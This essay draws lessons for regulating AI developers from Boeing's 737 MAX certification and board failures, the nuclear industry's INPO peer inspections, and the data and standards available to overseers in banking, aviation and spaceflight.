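Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, new flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve a new aircraft before airlines can fly it, but it doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve parts of the design on its behalf. The FAA used to choose these employees, and they reported to it. By the time Boeing developed the 737 MAX, Boeing chose them and they reported to Boeing managers.

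In a 2020 report, a US House committee cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016 of employees who represented the FAA. Of those who replied, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS went wrong in a simulator, long enough to lose the aircraft. Some of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

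Governments that want to approve AI models before release will have the same shortage of experts and may be tempted to let a developer's safety staff do the work. Boeing's experience suggests that the regulator should at least choose these staff and control their pay. METR's evaluators at Anthropic are better placed in one respect, because Anthropic doesn't employ them, but no regulator has authorized them to withhold approval.

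In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the employees an aircraft manufacturer selects and barred managers from interfering with their work. The same law created an expert panel, which reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and interviewed over 250 people. The panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation by reorganising these employees' unit, but that managers could still influence unit members' salaries and place in the order of layoffs. It also found a disconnect between what senior managers said about safety and what other employees experienced.

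### Boeing's board

Boeing's chief executive during the crashes, Dennis Muilenburg, was an aerospace engineer who had spent his whole career at the company. His engineering knowledge didn't make up for a board that never asked about aircraft safety in any organised way.

Shareholders sued the directors, and in September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery let most of the case go ahead. A judge must assume at that stage that the allegations are true, but the shareholders had obtained internal board records to support them. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The directors set aside no regular time for it, and employees had no established way to bring complaints to the board. After the first crash, the directors did not hold a call about it for more than three weeks, and attendance was optional.

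The case settled before trial, and the directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million. The settlement also required Boeing to appoint an ombudsman for employees and add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety.

Boeing's board had by then created a safety committee and a central safety organisation that reported to it. In 2021 it added a former head of GE's aircraft engine business and a former airline pilot as directors. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts. Nobody died. Federal investigators blamed Boeing's training and oversight of its factory workers.

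Boeing had adopted most of what people now recommend for AI developers, but it still failed to ensure that mechanics put the bolts back. The new committee may have prevented other accidents, and factory practices take longer to change than a board does. But directors learn about the factory floor only through reports, and the expert panel's finding about the gap between managers and other employees suggests that those reports were too favourable.

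### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

The American nuclear industry set up its own safety inspectorate after part of a reactor melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. By the end of that year, the electricity companies that owned nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies' plants. It grades the plant from 1 to 5 and reports the result in confidence to the company's chief executive.

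INPO can't close a plant, but companies have several reasons to listen to it. The political scientist Joseph Rees called them "hostages of each other" in his 1994 book of that name, because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. At a yearly meeting, INPO also tells chief executives how their plants compare, so the head of a badly run plant has to sit among colleagues who know it. The industry's insurer charges less for plants with good grades from INPO. INPO also has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant.

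INPO criticised Peach Bottom, another nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, for years without getting its owner to make the necessary changes. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a harsh assessment of top management, and within months the chief executive and the president had left. Peer pressure worked only when the NRC's shutdown was already costing the owner money.

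American nuclear plants have become much more reliable, going from under 60% of capacity around 1980 to about 90% by the early 2000s. INPO probably contributed, but so did stricter regulation, and many owners began to earn more when their plants stayed open. INPO and the NRC also both missed years of corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid.

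AI developers depend on each other's safety too, since a disaster caused by one company's model could bring strict laws for all of them. But when INPO began, most electricity companies had a regional monopoly, so they lost nothing by showing other companies how they worked. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and researchers, so each would be reluctant to let the other's engineers examine its next model. Independent evaluators could do the inspections, though they would know less about running a frontier lab. An insurer could still charge less to developers with good grades, if it could estimate what an AI catastrophe might cost.

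### Long records and settled standards

Overseers in these industries had much more data, experience and precise standards to work with than anyone has in AI. Banks have decades of figures on how often borrowers fail to repay. Hospitals can compare death rates for the same operation. Nuclear inspectors visit plants of similar design year after year. In aviation, a failure that would destroy the aircraft must happen no more than about once in a billion flying hours.

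AI developers have no such records, and they are already selling another model by the time they learn how one fails. Their auditors also lack accepted standards like those that bank and airline auditors can often use.

Yet many of the failures occurred where overseers had records or standards and misread them. Banks' figures on mortgages came largely from years of rising house prices. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to an MCAS failure within seconds, so it put such a failure in a less serious category. As a result, the strictest requirements didn't apply and the software could rely on one sensor. NASA had photographs of foam coming off on dozens of flights and took the safe landings as evidence that the foam loss didn't matter. OpenAI's staff made a similar judgement about the warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face.
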